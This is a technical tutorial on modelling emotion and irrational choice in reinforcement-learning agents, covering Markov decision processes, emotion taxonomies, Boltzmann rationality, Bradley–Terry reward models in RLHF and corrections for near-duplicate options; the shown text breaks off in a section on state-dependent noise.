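# Modelling emotion and irrational behaviour in reinforcement-learning agents

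## Rewards, planners and the places where emotion can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns what to do from numerical rewards. The agent may be a program or a robot, and psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe people and animals. They assign each outcome a value for how good or bad it is for the person or animal, and treat behaviour as an attempt to get the highest total value. This describes much behaviour well, but it fails in familiar ways. People press the wrong button, shop differently when they are hungry, say things in anger that they take back within the hour, and put off the dentist for years.

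Researchers can build such failures into the model by adding randomness to the agent's choices, changing the reward while an emotion lasts, computing a mood from the agent's recent surprises, or giving the agent a faulty planning method. Two of these models can predict the same action from different goals, which matters when inferring a person's goals from their behaviour.

### The decision problem

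All of these models start from a Markov decision process. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of the field, defines it as five parts, $\{S, A, T, r, \gamma\}$. $S$ is the set of states the agent can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions it can take. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $r$ assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the agent. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$.

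A policy $\pi$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

The best policy always picks an action whose Q-value is the highest that any policy can reach.

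A rat stands at a fork. A crumb worth 2 lies on the left, and eating it ends the trial. An empty passage on the right leads to a chamber with a lever, and pressing the lever delivers a pellet worth 10 and ends the trial. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left is worth 2 and turning right is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$, so the best policy goes right. With $\gamma = 0.1$, turning right is worth only 1, so the best policy goes left.

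The rat does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it corrects its estimate after every step by means of the temporal-difference error, which is what it just received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent has just reached, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of the error goes into the new estimate. Let $\alpha = 0.5$ and let every estimate start at 0. On its first trip to the right, the rat finds nothing in the passage, so $\delta = 0$. At the lever it gets 10 where it expected 0, so $\delta = 10$ and the lever's estimate rises to 5. On the second trip the passage is still empty, but the lever's higher estimate now raises the estimate for turning right at the fork: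 $\delta = 0 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 4.5$, and the new estimate is 2.25, already more than the crumb is worth. With further trips, the estimates approach 9 for turning right and 10 for the lever, and the errors approach 0.

*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) uses a variant of the formula that replaces Q-learning's maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent takes next. The error then measures surprise relative to the agent's own policy, including its mistakes.

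### Running the model backwards

So far the reasoning has gone from a reward function to behaviour. Reward inference, also known as inverse reinforcement learning, goes the other way and estimates the reward function from what the agent does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, use Bayes' rule for it. If $\theta$ stands for a candidate reward function and $\xi$ for the observed sequence of states and actions, then

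$$P(\theta \mid \xi) = \frac{P(\xi \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\xi \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

Suppose an observer does not know whether a pellet is worth 10 or 1 to this rat, and considers both equally likely. She assumes that the rat takes the better branch nine times in ten. This is a crude stand-in for the usual assumption, Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of $\beta$ times its Q-value. After the rat turns right once, she is 90 per cent confident that the pellet is worth 10. After a second right turn, she is almost 99 per cent confident.

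Everything here depends on $P(\xi \mid \theta)$, the probability of the behaviour given the reward, and specifying it requires an assumption about how the agent gets from reward to behaviour. That link is called the planner. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) treats it as a function $p$ from reward functions to policies. The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases, while the reward function $R$ represents what they are pursuing. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with an observed policy if $p(R)$ equals that policy. Several pairs can be compatible with the same policy, so behaviour alone does not determine the pair.

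An observer who is wrong about how the rat plans can also be wrong about what it wants. Suppose the pellet is really worth 10 to the rat, but the rat plans as if $\gamma$ were 0.1 and so turns left. The observer, who still assumes the rat is far-sighted, concludes with 90 per cent confidence that it hardly cares for pellets. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that her model of how the agent chooses differs from how it actually chooses. More data will not correct the error, because each further left turn makes her more confident in the wrong answer.

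Chan and colleagues define an agent as irrational if, for at least one reward function, its planner returns a policy with lower expected value than the best policy. The definition applies to the planner as a whole, not to single acts. A short-sighted rat for which the pellet is worth 1 turns left, as a perfect planner would, but it is still irrational because the same planner would choose a worse policy than the best one if pellets were worth 10. Since the definition compares expected values under a given reward function, neither bad luck nor unusual preferences make an agent irrational. A rat that prefers the sound of the lever to any food is irrational only if it plans poorly for hearing that sound.

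*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) defines irrationality more loosely, as any deviation of the planner from a perfectly rational one, and posits that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can deduce the reward. This works only to the extent that the planner turns different rewards into different behaviour. A perfect planner sends the rat to the right whether the pellet is worth 10 or 20, so watching the rat at this fork can't show which value is correct.

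### What psychologists mean by an emotion

None of this includes emotion yet, and psychologists disagree about what would have to be added. Moerland and colleagues describe three accounts of emotion that modellers have used.

According to the categorical account, there is a small set of basic emotions, each with its own characteristic response and tendency to act. Fear, for example, leads to avoidance. Paul Ekman's list is based on facial expressions that people recognise across cultures, and consists of anger, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust. Other lists range from 2 emotions to 18, so the number is not settled.

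The dimensional account places all affective states in a continuous space rather than dividing them into separate emotions. Its usual axes are valence (how positive or negative the state is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Fear, for example, has negative valence and high arousal. Anger and disgust are awkwardly close together on these axes. Some versions add dominance, the sense of being in control, as a third axis.

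Appraisal theory explains an emotion by the evaluation that produced it. A person judges how novel an event is, how relevant it is to their goals, whether it helps or harms those goals, and how well they can cope with it. The pattern of judgements determines the emotion. On this view, a person becomes angry when they see a situation as harmful to their goals, hold another person responsible and feel at least some power to respond. The theory describes the structure of emotions well but, as Moerland and colleagues remark, it is weak at explaining where the appraisals come from.

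Appraisal theory is about how an emotion starts, while the categorical account is mostly about what the emotion makes people do. The two therefore compete less than one might expect, and a modeller needs both.

### Where emotion arises

Moerland and colleagues found 52 papers that combine emotion with reinforcement learning and sorted them by the source of the emotion and by its effect. The four sources are homeostasis, appraisal, the value signals used in learning, and hard-wiring.

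Homeostasis is the regulation of internal variables such as energy, water or bodily integrity. Each variable $h_i$ has a set point $h_i^{*}$, and its distance from the set point is a drive, such as hunger. The overall drive is a weighted sum,

$$D_t = \sum_i \theta_i\,\lvert h_i^{*} - h_{i,t}\rvert$$

where $\theta_i$ now stands for the importance of variable $i$. Some modellers derive a general well-being from the total and treat its rises and falls as happiness and unhappiness. Others tie particular emotions to particular variables. In an early robot by Gadanho and Hallam, low energy produced sadness and collisions produced fear.

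Appraisals depend on the agent's history and its model of the world, regardless of what the particular state contains. The survey gives simple formulas for some of them. Motivational relevance can be $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the estimated distance to the goal, so a goal three steps away scores 0.25. Recency can be $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent was last in that place, so a place it left one step ago scores 0 and one it left ten steps ago scores 0.9. Other appraisals are harder to express as formulas. Three groups measured "control" in ways that probably don't capture the same thing: one counted visits to the state, another took the ratio of the agent's successes to its failures, and a third checked whether there were obstacles in the way.

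One way to avoid choosing the signals arbitrarily is to find them with a search procedure. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes work that evolved appraisal signals by genetic programming, a method that breeds formulas and keeps those that perform well. The evolved signals improved performance on several tasks and corresponded to psychological dimensions such as valence, novelty and coping potential. This is mildly encouraging for appraisal theory, though researchers have some freedom in deciding which dimension a formula resembles.

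Emotion can also be computed directly from the learning signals defined above. Some models treat the value of a state as the emotion, with the positive part as hope and the negative part as fear. Others use the temporal-difference error, which makes joy a pleasant surprise and distress an unpleasant one. Adding the same constant to every reward changes a value-based emotion, but not one computed from temporal-difference errors. Still other models compare recent average reward with the long-run average.

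Hard-wiring connects a sensor directly to an emotion. For example, a collision might trigger frustration. Moerland and colleagues consider this the least useful option because it doesn't explain where emotions come from.

The same word can therefore stand for very different quantities. In the surveyed papers, fear is defined as pain, pain combined with novelty, the worst Q-value the agent remembers for a state, or an anticipated negative temporal-difference error. A claim that "fear" improves learning means little without the paper's formula for fear.

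### What emotion acts on

Once an emotion exists, it may change any of four parts of the learning loop, or none.

| Emotion acts on | What changes | Example in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | An internal term joins the external reward | The fall in the overall drive, $D_{t-1}-D_t$, counts as reward |
| State | The emotion becomes part of the situation, giving Q-values $Q(s,a,e)$ | Maggie, a social robot, learns separate action values for when it is afraid |
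| Learning settings | The learning rate, the discount factor or the randomness of choice | Fear lowers the discount factor, so the agent looks less far ahead |
| Action selection | How the agent chooses, given its values | High frustration makes the agent switch to another behaviour |
| Nothing | Behaviour stays the same; the emotion can still inform an onlooker | Joy and distress that only display the temporal-difference error |

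The first row covers a large group of papers. For example, if a robot's energy has a set point of 10 and is now at 6, a meal that adds 3 cuts the drive from 4 to 1 and earns a reward of 3. The same meal at full energy earns nothing, or a negative reward if the level can rise above the set point.

An observer needs to distinguish the reward from the planner when reading these rows, though an engineer may not. An emotion that alters the reward changes what the agent is modelled as pursuing, while one that alters the discount factor or the randomness of choice changes the planner and leaves the goal the same. If emotion is added to the state, the reward function and planner can both stay fixed while the agent acts differently when afraid than when calm. An observer who cannot see the fear will then take the agent to be inconsistent.

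An agent's behaviour does not always show which row applies. Moerland and colleagues point to two ways of making an agent seek out places it has not visited lately. A designer can give it a reward bonus based on recency, or let happiness switch it to a set of values that favours such places. The agent behaves similarly in both designs, but in the first it seeks novelty, while in the second its mood has changed how it chooses.

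Researchers also disagree about which emotion should control which setting of a learning algorithm. Kenji Doya had proposed links between brain chemicals and these settings, for example between serotonin and the discount factor. Two groups applied the idea to emotions, with fear setting the learning rate in one system and the discount factor in the other.

The bottom row covers signals that change nothing in the agent but may still be useful to a person watching it. Hilpert and colleagues built one for human teachers of robots, who often assume that a robot that keeps failing is not learning. Their "Insight" signal is the average absolute temporal-difference error over the last five steps. They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot in an 8 × 8 grid, with rewards for dirt (0.5) and for the exit (1), and a penalty of 1 for breaking a vase. During training the peak of the signal moved from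 the exit back towards the start, just as value spread back from the rat's lever to the fork. The signal continued in shrinking waves after the robot's performance had levelled off, so learning went on without a visible change in behaviour. Vases produced the highest average signal, because a robot that avoids them never has the chance to learn to predict the penalty. Hilpert and colleagues have not yet shown the signal to real teachers, so it is not known whether it helps them.

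The map is best read as a list of possibilities, because the evidence in the 52 papers is limited. Many report that agents with emotions earned more reward or learned faster than agents without. But Moerland and colleagues found no case of one group reproducing another's test scenario. Most groups had built their own small worlds, and several papers left out how the emotion was computed. In two of the appraisal models, the emotional agent also had an estimate of its distance to the goal, which the unemotional agent lacked, and that alone could account for some of the advantage. Evidence that an emotion-like signal helps a robot through a maze is also evidence about engineering, and doesn't establish whether human fear or joy works that way.

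### Later additions to the map

Newer surveys keep most of these places and add others. According to Hilpert and colleagues, a recent taxonomy by Barthet and colleagues has affect shaping rewards, driving policies and forming part of the state, which are three of the rows above. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also covers modern generative systems. It treats emotion as a reinforcement signal, as a condition supplied to a model (such as an emotion label that steers its output) and as an influence on which goals take priority.

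The most important addition here is memory. In the systems Li and colleagues describe, emotional intensity determines which events a system stores long-term and recalls first. Such an agent could learn from a skewed sample of its past and arrive at skewed Q-values, even with nothing wrong in its reward function or action-selection method. Li and colleagues also grade how mature each function is, rating emotion-weighted memory "partial", reward-based emotion "early" and homeostatic drives "absent". The last grade is hard to reconcile with the earlier survey, which lists homeostatic agents going back to 1998.

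Other recent work focuses on the user's emotions rather than the agent's. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 298 studies, of which 32 per cent concern recognising human emotion and 30 per cent concern expressing emotion in text, speech or faces. Only a quarter deal with how an emotion arises inside an agent and affects its decisions. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes emotion in the state, as with Maggie's fear, but the emotion is the user's, estimated from the sentiment of their text, their tone of voice or what they report about themselves.

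Nearly all of these designs were meant to improve an agent's performance. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) instead adjusts appraisals to produce pathology. It models seven disorders in a single agent that moves through a simulated space, with a severity that the experimenter can adjust. It uses emotion to explain why behaviour goes wrong, and in that respect it is closer to the study of human irrationality than most of the work surveyed here.

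## Random noise in choice: Boltzmann rationality

The observer who watched the rat assumed that it takes the better branch nine times in ten, however much better that branch is. It makes more sense for mistakes to become rarer as they become more expensive. Boltzmann rationality builds this in:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}$$

Each action gets a weight that grows exponentially with its Q-value, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Chan and colleagues call this the most popular model of random error in reward inference. The name comes from physics, where Boltzmann's formula for the energies of particles has the same form and β is the inverse of temperature.

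If a piece of cheese worth 7 replaces the crumb, turning right is worth 9 and turning left is worth 7. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on the difference between these values, which is 2, so the probability of turning right is $1/(1+e^{-2\beta})$.

| β | Turns right (worth 9) | Turns left (worth 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
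| 2 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The formula also makes the observer more cautious. With the original crumb and a pellet worth 10, the gap is 7, and a rat with a β of about 0.31 turns correctly nine times in ten. If the pellet were worth only 1, turning right would be worth 0.9 and the crumb 2, but the same rat would still turn right 41 per cent of the time. Seeing the rat turn right once therefore makes the observer 68 per cent confident that the pellet is worth 10, compared with 90 per cent under her cruder assumption.

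### Where the formula comes from

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) traces the formula to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. In Luce's choice rule, every option $o$ has a positive desirability $v(o)$, and a person picks it with probability $v(o)/\sum_{o'} v(o')$. The odds between two options therefore depend only on those two. Setting $v(o)=e^{R(o)}$, where $R$ is the reward, gives the Luce–Shepard rule, which roboticists call the Boltzmann model when the options are trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The exponential is an extra assumption, since Luce's rule would work with any positive function.

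Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, arrived at the same formula by asking what an observer may assume. They wanted to learn how taxi drivers choose routes. A route $\zeta$ has features $f_\zeta$, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The observer knows the average features $\tilde f$ of the routes that drivers took, and looks for a distribution $P$ over routes with the same averages. Many distributions qualify, so she takes the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and adds no preferences beyond those the averages require. To find it, she maximises $-\sum P\log P$ subject to $\sum P(\zeta)f_\zeta=\tilde f$ and $\sum P(\zeta)=1$. With multipliers $\theta$ and $\mu$ for the two constraints, setting the derivative to zero gives

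$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+\theta^{\top}f_\zeta+\mu=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{\theta^{\top}f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers $\theta$ turn out to be the reward weights, with β folded into them. This argument is about the observer's ignorance. It would hold even if every driver had a perfectly good reason for every turn.

A third derivation starts with the agent, and supposes that careful choice is costly. Let $\rho$ be the agent's default policy, which it follows if it doesn't deliberate. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, have the agent maximise its expected value minus a cost for moving away from the default:

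$$F[\pi]=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ. The factor $1/\beta$ is the price of information in units of reward, so deliberation is cheap when β is high. To find the best policy, first combine the two sums:

$$F[\pi]=-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}}$$

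The denominator would itself be a policy if it added up to 1 over all actions. It adds up to $Z=\sum_a\rho(a)e^{\beta Q(a)}$, so divide by $Z$ and call the result $\pi^{*}$:

$$\pi^{*}(a)=\frac{\rho(a)\,e^{\beta Q(a)}}{Z}$$

Replacing the denominator with $Z\pi^{*}(a)$ splits the objective in two:

$$F[\pi]=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^{*}(a)}$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second is a KL divergence, which by Gibbs' inequality is never negative and equals 0 only when $\pi=\pi^{*}$, so $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy. If the default $\rho$ gives every action the same probability, it cancels and the Boltzmann formula remains.

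The rat with the cheese shows the trade-off at β = 1. Always turning right earns a reward of 9 but incurs an information penalty of 0.69, which leaves 8.31. Turning right 88 per cent of the time earns only 8.76 on average, but the penalty falls to 0.33, which leaves 8.43. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) sets a fixed limit on the KL divergence instead of penalising it and derives the same kind of policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a method for training language models, uses the same algebra with a reference model as the default. There β multiplies the penalty, so it is the inverse of the β used here.

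Ortega and colleagues justify the logarithm in the cost by treating deliberation as a random search. Hitting a target of probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average. They require that the cost depend continuously on $p$, that rarer targets cost more, and that the costs of successive stages of a search add up. Since the probabilities of successive stages multiply, the cost must satisfy $f(pq)=f(p)+f(q)$, and only a logarithm meets all these conditions. The search also gives the agent a simple way to choose. It draws an action from the default, accepts it with probability $e^{\beta(Q(a)-Q_{\max})}$, and otherwise draws again. The agent needs to know the value of the best action, $Q_{\max}$, but it doesn't need to compare all its options. At β = 1 the rat would accept every right turn it draws and 13.5 per cent of left turns, and so would go right 88 per cent of the time.

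None of this shows that people incur such a cost. Ortega and colleagues remark that for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy maximises. The default policy also affects choices. If the rat has a habit of turning left nine times in ten, then at β = 1 it turns right only 45 per cent of the time, although right is better. The usual formula leaves out such habits.

### Noise at each step or over whole paths

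The formula can apply to single actions or to whole trajectories, and the two sometimes give different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver with three equally good paths from A to B. One is a direct road, and the other two share a turning at A and split further on. If the noise applies to whole paths, each path has a probability of one third. If it applies at each junction, the driver takes the direct road half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, because there are only two options at A.

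Both kinds of noise can produce odd results for an observer. Suppose β is 1, the direct road is worth 0, and the other two routes, which share a turning, are worth 0.5 and 0.4. With noise at each junction and Q-values that assume perfect driving afterwards, the driver takes the best route 33 per cent of the time and the worst, the direct road, 38 per cent. With noise over whole paths, a better path is always more likely than a worse one, but a worse single action can be more likely than a better one. If the two routes that share a turning are instead worth −0.4 each, the driver takes that turning 57 per cent of the time, because the two routes together are more likely than the direct road.

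It is possible to write path noise as noise at each step, provided that the Q-values change. The value of a state then has to be the "soft" value

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

which is higher when more good options lie ahead. Chan and colleagues use yet another version, in which the agent expects to make its usual random mistakes later on. Take β = 1 again, with the direct road worth 0 and the two routes behind the turning worth 1 and −1:

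| How the driver values the turning | Its value | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| As if all later choices will be perfect | 1.00 | 73% |
| As the average over later, noisy choices | 0.76 | 68% |
| By the soft value (noise over whole paths) | 1.13 | 76% |

Two papers that both report β = 1 may therefore describe different behaviour. The cost-of-information argument doesn't settle which version is right. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) adds up the information cost over future steps and obtains the exponential rule at each step, but the choice probabilities still depend on the default. With three equal paths, a driver whose default is to toss a coin at every junction will take them 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, while one whose default is to pick a path at random will take each a third of the time.

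Path noise fits the taxi data modestly better than step-by-step noise. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, cut them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded any that were too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted the models to a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the rest. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 77.3 per cent for the step-by-step model and 72.4 per cent for predicting the fastest route. The advantage was clearer in the probabilities the models gave to the routes drivers took, which were nearly three times higher under the path model than under the step-by-step model on (geometric) average.

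Modelling noise over whole trajectories works less well when the outcomes of actions are random, because, as Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, a person can't then select a trajectory in advance. They treat a demonstration as a series of choices, each made after seeing the result of the previous one, and use soft values for each choice.

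### What the model predicts

Taking the ratio of two probabilities in the formula gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\beta\,\bigl(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)\bigr)$$

Large mistakes are therefore rarer than small ones. At β = 1, an agent facing two actions takes the worse one 38 per cent of the time if the gap in value is 0.5, 12 per cent if it is 2, and less than 0.1 per cent if it is 7. The average loss, which is the gap times the probability of the mistake, peaks at about $0.28/\beta$, when the gap is about $1.3/\beta$. Someone who keeps losing large amounts in simple two-way choices doesn't fit the model, unless β is so low that they choose almost at random when the gap is small.

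If β is at least 0 and the default favours no action, an agent is never more likely to choose a worse action than a better one, as ranked by the Q-values it uses. It can pick the worse action several times in a row by chance, but it can't favour that action in the long run. As the habitual rat and the driver at the turning show, this can fail if the default favours some actions over others or if the observer computes Q-values differently from the agent. Ortega and colleagues also allow a negative β, which reverses the order and makes the worst action the most likely. They use it to model an opponent working against the agent.

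Errors at different times are also independent, given the state. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. At β = 1, the probability of B is 72 per cent. The person then takes A four days running, which has a probability of about 1 in 200 under the model. An observer who uses this model and is sure of the rewards still predicts B with 72 per cent probability on the fifth day, because the state is the same and the earlier choices don't affect the next one.

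This is the least believable of the predictions, because people have habits. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the noise once, to the whole policy. In their model, a person draws a policy with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its expected return, and then sticks to it. After choosing A for four days, the person has a 73 per cent chance of choosing it on the fifth. In *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook together, the model predicted people's actions far more accurately than ordinary Boltzmann rationality. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that an observer who mistakes consistent errors for noise can end up with a worse estimate of the reward than she began with.

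### Comparing two options

If there are just two options, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the Boltzmann formula becomes

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\beta r_1}}{e^{\beta r_1}+e^{\beta r_2}}=\sigma\bigl(\beta(r_1-r_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

With β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. In its original form, each item $i$ has a strength $p_i$ and beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) converts between the two forms by setting $p_i=e^{r_i}$.

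Developers use this model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on human judgements. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$ to the quantity that training minimises. A comparison adds 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

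*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) applied the rule to short clips of an agent's behaviour, and compared the clips' scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. People could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers left out the pairs that people couldn't compare, since the formula can't represent that answer.

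Economists had long fitted the same formula to consumers' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies reward-model training as maximum-likelihood estimation of a discrete-choice model. If people follow Luce's rule, the method recovers their reward up to an added constant. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) calls the rule a reasonable hypothesis and says that whether it is correct is essentially an empirical question.

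Comparisons from several people raise a further difficulty. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no method can reliably recover the average reward of just two people who each follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. For example, if one person is indifferent between two answers and the other values the first 10 points more, their pooled choices favour the first answer 75 per cent of the time. If the second person valued it 20 points more, the average gap would double from 5 to 10, but the pooled share would change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to either set of choices gives a gap of about 1.1.

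### Beta and the scale of the reward

β and the Q-values enter the formula only as a product. Multiply every reward by 10 and divide β by 10, and all the probabilities stay the same. A rat that turns right 88 per cent of the time may be choosing between 9 and 7 with β = 1, between 90 and 70 with β = 0.1, or between 0.9 and 0.7 with β = 10. In ordinary words, it may care a great deal and choose carelessly, or care very little and choose carefully. No number of further choices will tell the observer which, and this is so for all three ways of computing Q-values in the table above.

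She can still infer from the choices the order of the options and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If she knows that the rewards haven't changed, she can also compare β between two situations and might find, for instance, that the rat is half as reliable when it is tired. But she can't compare strength of feeling between two people. If one picks tea over coffee 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the first may like tea more or may just be more consistent.

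In practice, researchers fix one of the two quantities. Ghosal and colleagues note that many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that RLHF usually holds β constant across people and comparisons, though some versions let it vary. When β is fixed, the reward is measured in units of the person's own noise. This doesn't matter for ranking answers, but the scores have no meaning outside the fitted model.

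Ghosal and colleagues measured β separately by showing people a known reward function and asking them to give feedback as if it were their own, which left β as the only unknown. They used four reward functions, with five rounds of feedback on each. The estimate applies to people's own goals only if they pursue those as reliably as assigned ones, which isn't obvious. Ghosal and colleagues mention that one could also estimate β without a known reward by averaging over possible rewards. The observer's prior beliefs about the size of the rewards would then fix the scale.

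### Near-copies of an option

Because the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, adding options reduces the probability of all the existing ones by the same proportion. This is a problem when the new options are near-copies of an old one. Bobu and colleagues imagine two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, each with a probability of 50 per cent. If two more paths are added that hardly differ from the one on the right, the formula gives each of the four paths 25 per cent. The chance of going left has halved, even though the person still has to decide between left and right. Economists have known of the problem since at least 1960, but it is worse for robots. A robot arm can move along a continuum of paths, and almost every path has countless near-copies, except those that pass through narrow gaps between obstacles or run close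 to the limits of a joint.

An earlier remedy, the attribute rule of Gul and colleagues, has the person first choose an attribute, such as "goes left", and then an option that has it. Bobu and colleagues adapted this to continuous paths by dividing each path's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$P(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}s(\xi,\xi')}$$

The similarity $s(\xi,\xi')$ is highest when two paths have the same features and decreases along a bell curve as their features diverge. A bandwidth, which the method sets automatically from a sample of paths, determines how quickly it decreases. In the example, the left path is similar only to itself, so it has a crowding of 1 and keeps its full weight. Each of the three right-hand paths has a crowding of 3 and keeps a third of its weight, so the probability of going left returns to 50 per cent.

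Bobu and colleagues showed such paths on a grid to 80 online participants, and excluded three who failed an attention check. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group saw three good paths on the right instead of one, and 41 per cent of them went left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and the corrected formula predicted 47.5 per cent. The data were inconsistent with the first prediction but compatible with the second. This is decent evidence against the plain formula, but weaker support for the correction, because only 37 people saw the extra paths. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over its neighbours, which neither formula predicted.

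Crowding also distorts reward inference. If a person demonstrates a path with many near-copies, the plain formula gives that path a low probability even under the correct reward, so the observer learns too little from it, and too much from a path with few neighbours. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each formula recovered the reward better than the other when the simulated person chose by that formula, so the correction helps only to the extent that people group similar options.

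Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example while keeping it away from a laptop. An arm can take too many paths to list, so the inference has to rely on a random sample of them, and its result can change with the sample. With one demonstration and up to 100 sampled paths in the laptop task, the corrected formula gave more consistent results than the plain one. With 300 or more paths the difference disappeared, and when they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the plain formula was more consistent. These results don't show which formula was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. The correction also needs to know which features people use to judge similarity. If it lacks a feature that makes every path look different to them, the plain formula may do better.

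Procaccia and colleagues show that near-copies also matter in pairwise comparisons when people disagree, even though each comparison involves only two options. Standard RLHF fitting ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Suppose that B beats A in 60 per cent of comparisons, A beats C in 80 per cent, and B beats C in 65 per cent. B then has the higher average, 62.5 per cent against A's 60. If a near-copy of C with the same results is added, A's average rises to 66.7 per cent and B's only to 63.3, so A now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

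Their remedy, which resembles that of Bobu and colleagues, gives less weight in the fit to answers that are similar to many others. They prove that near-copies then have little effect on the learned reward. In a test on a single prompt, with language models in place of human judges, adding near-copies changed the standard reward model significantly more than the weighted one.

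## Noise that varies with the situation, the person or the stage of learning

A fixed β implies that a person's choices are equally reliable regardless of fatigue, practice or whether they use a joystick or a questionnaire. Researchers have relaxed this assumption while keeping the exponential formula. Some let β vary with the state, the kind of feedback or the individual answer. Others keep β fixed and either apply the noise once to a whole policy or let the agent's Q-values start out wrong and improve with experience.

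### Noise that depends on the state

The simplest change is to replace β with a function of the state:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta(s)\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta(s)\,Q(s,b)}}$$

If the state includes how tired or agitated the agent is, β can fall as fatigue or agitation rises. Suppose the rat at the fork has a β of 1 when calm and 0.25 when agitated. When the cheese is on the left, turning right is worth 9 and turning left is worth 7, so the rat turns right 88 per cent of the time when calm and 62 per cent when agitated.

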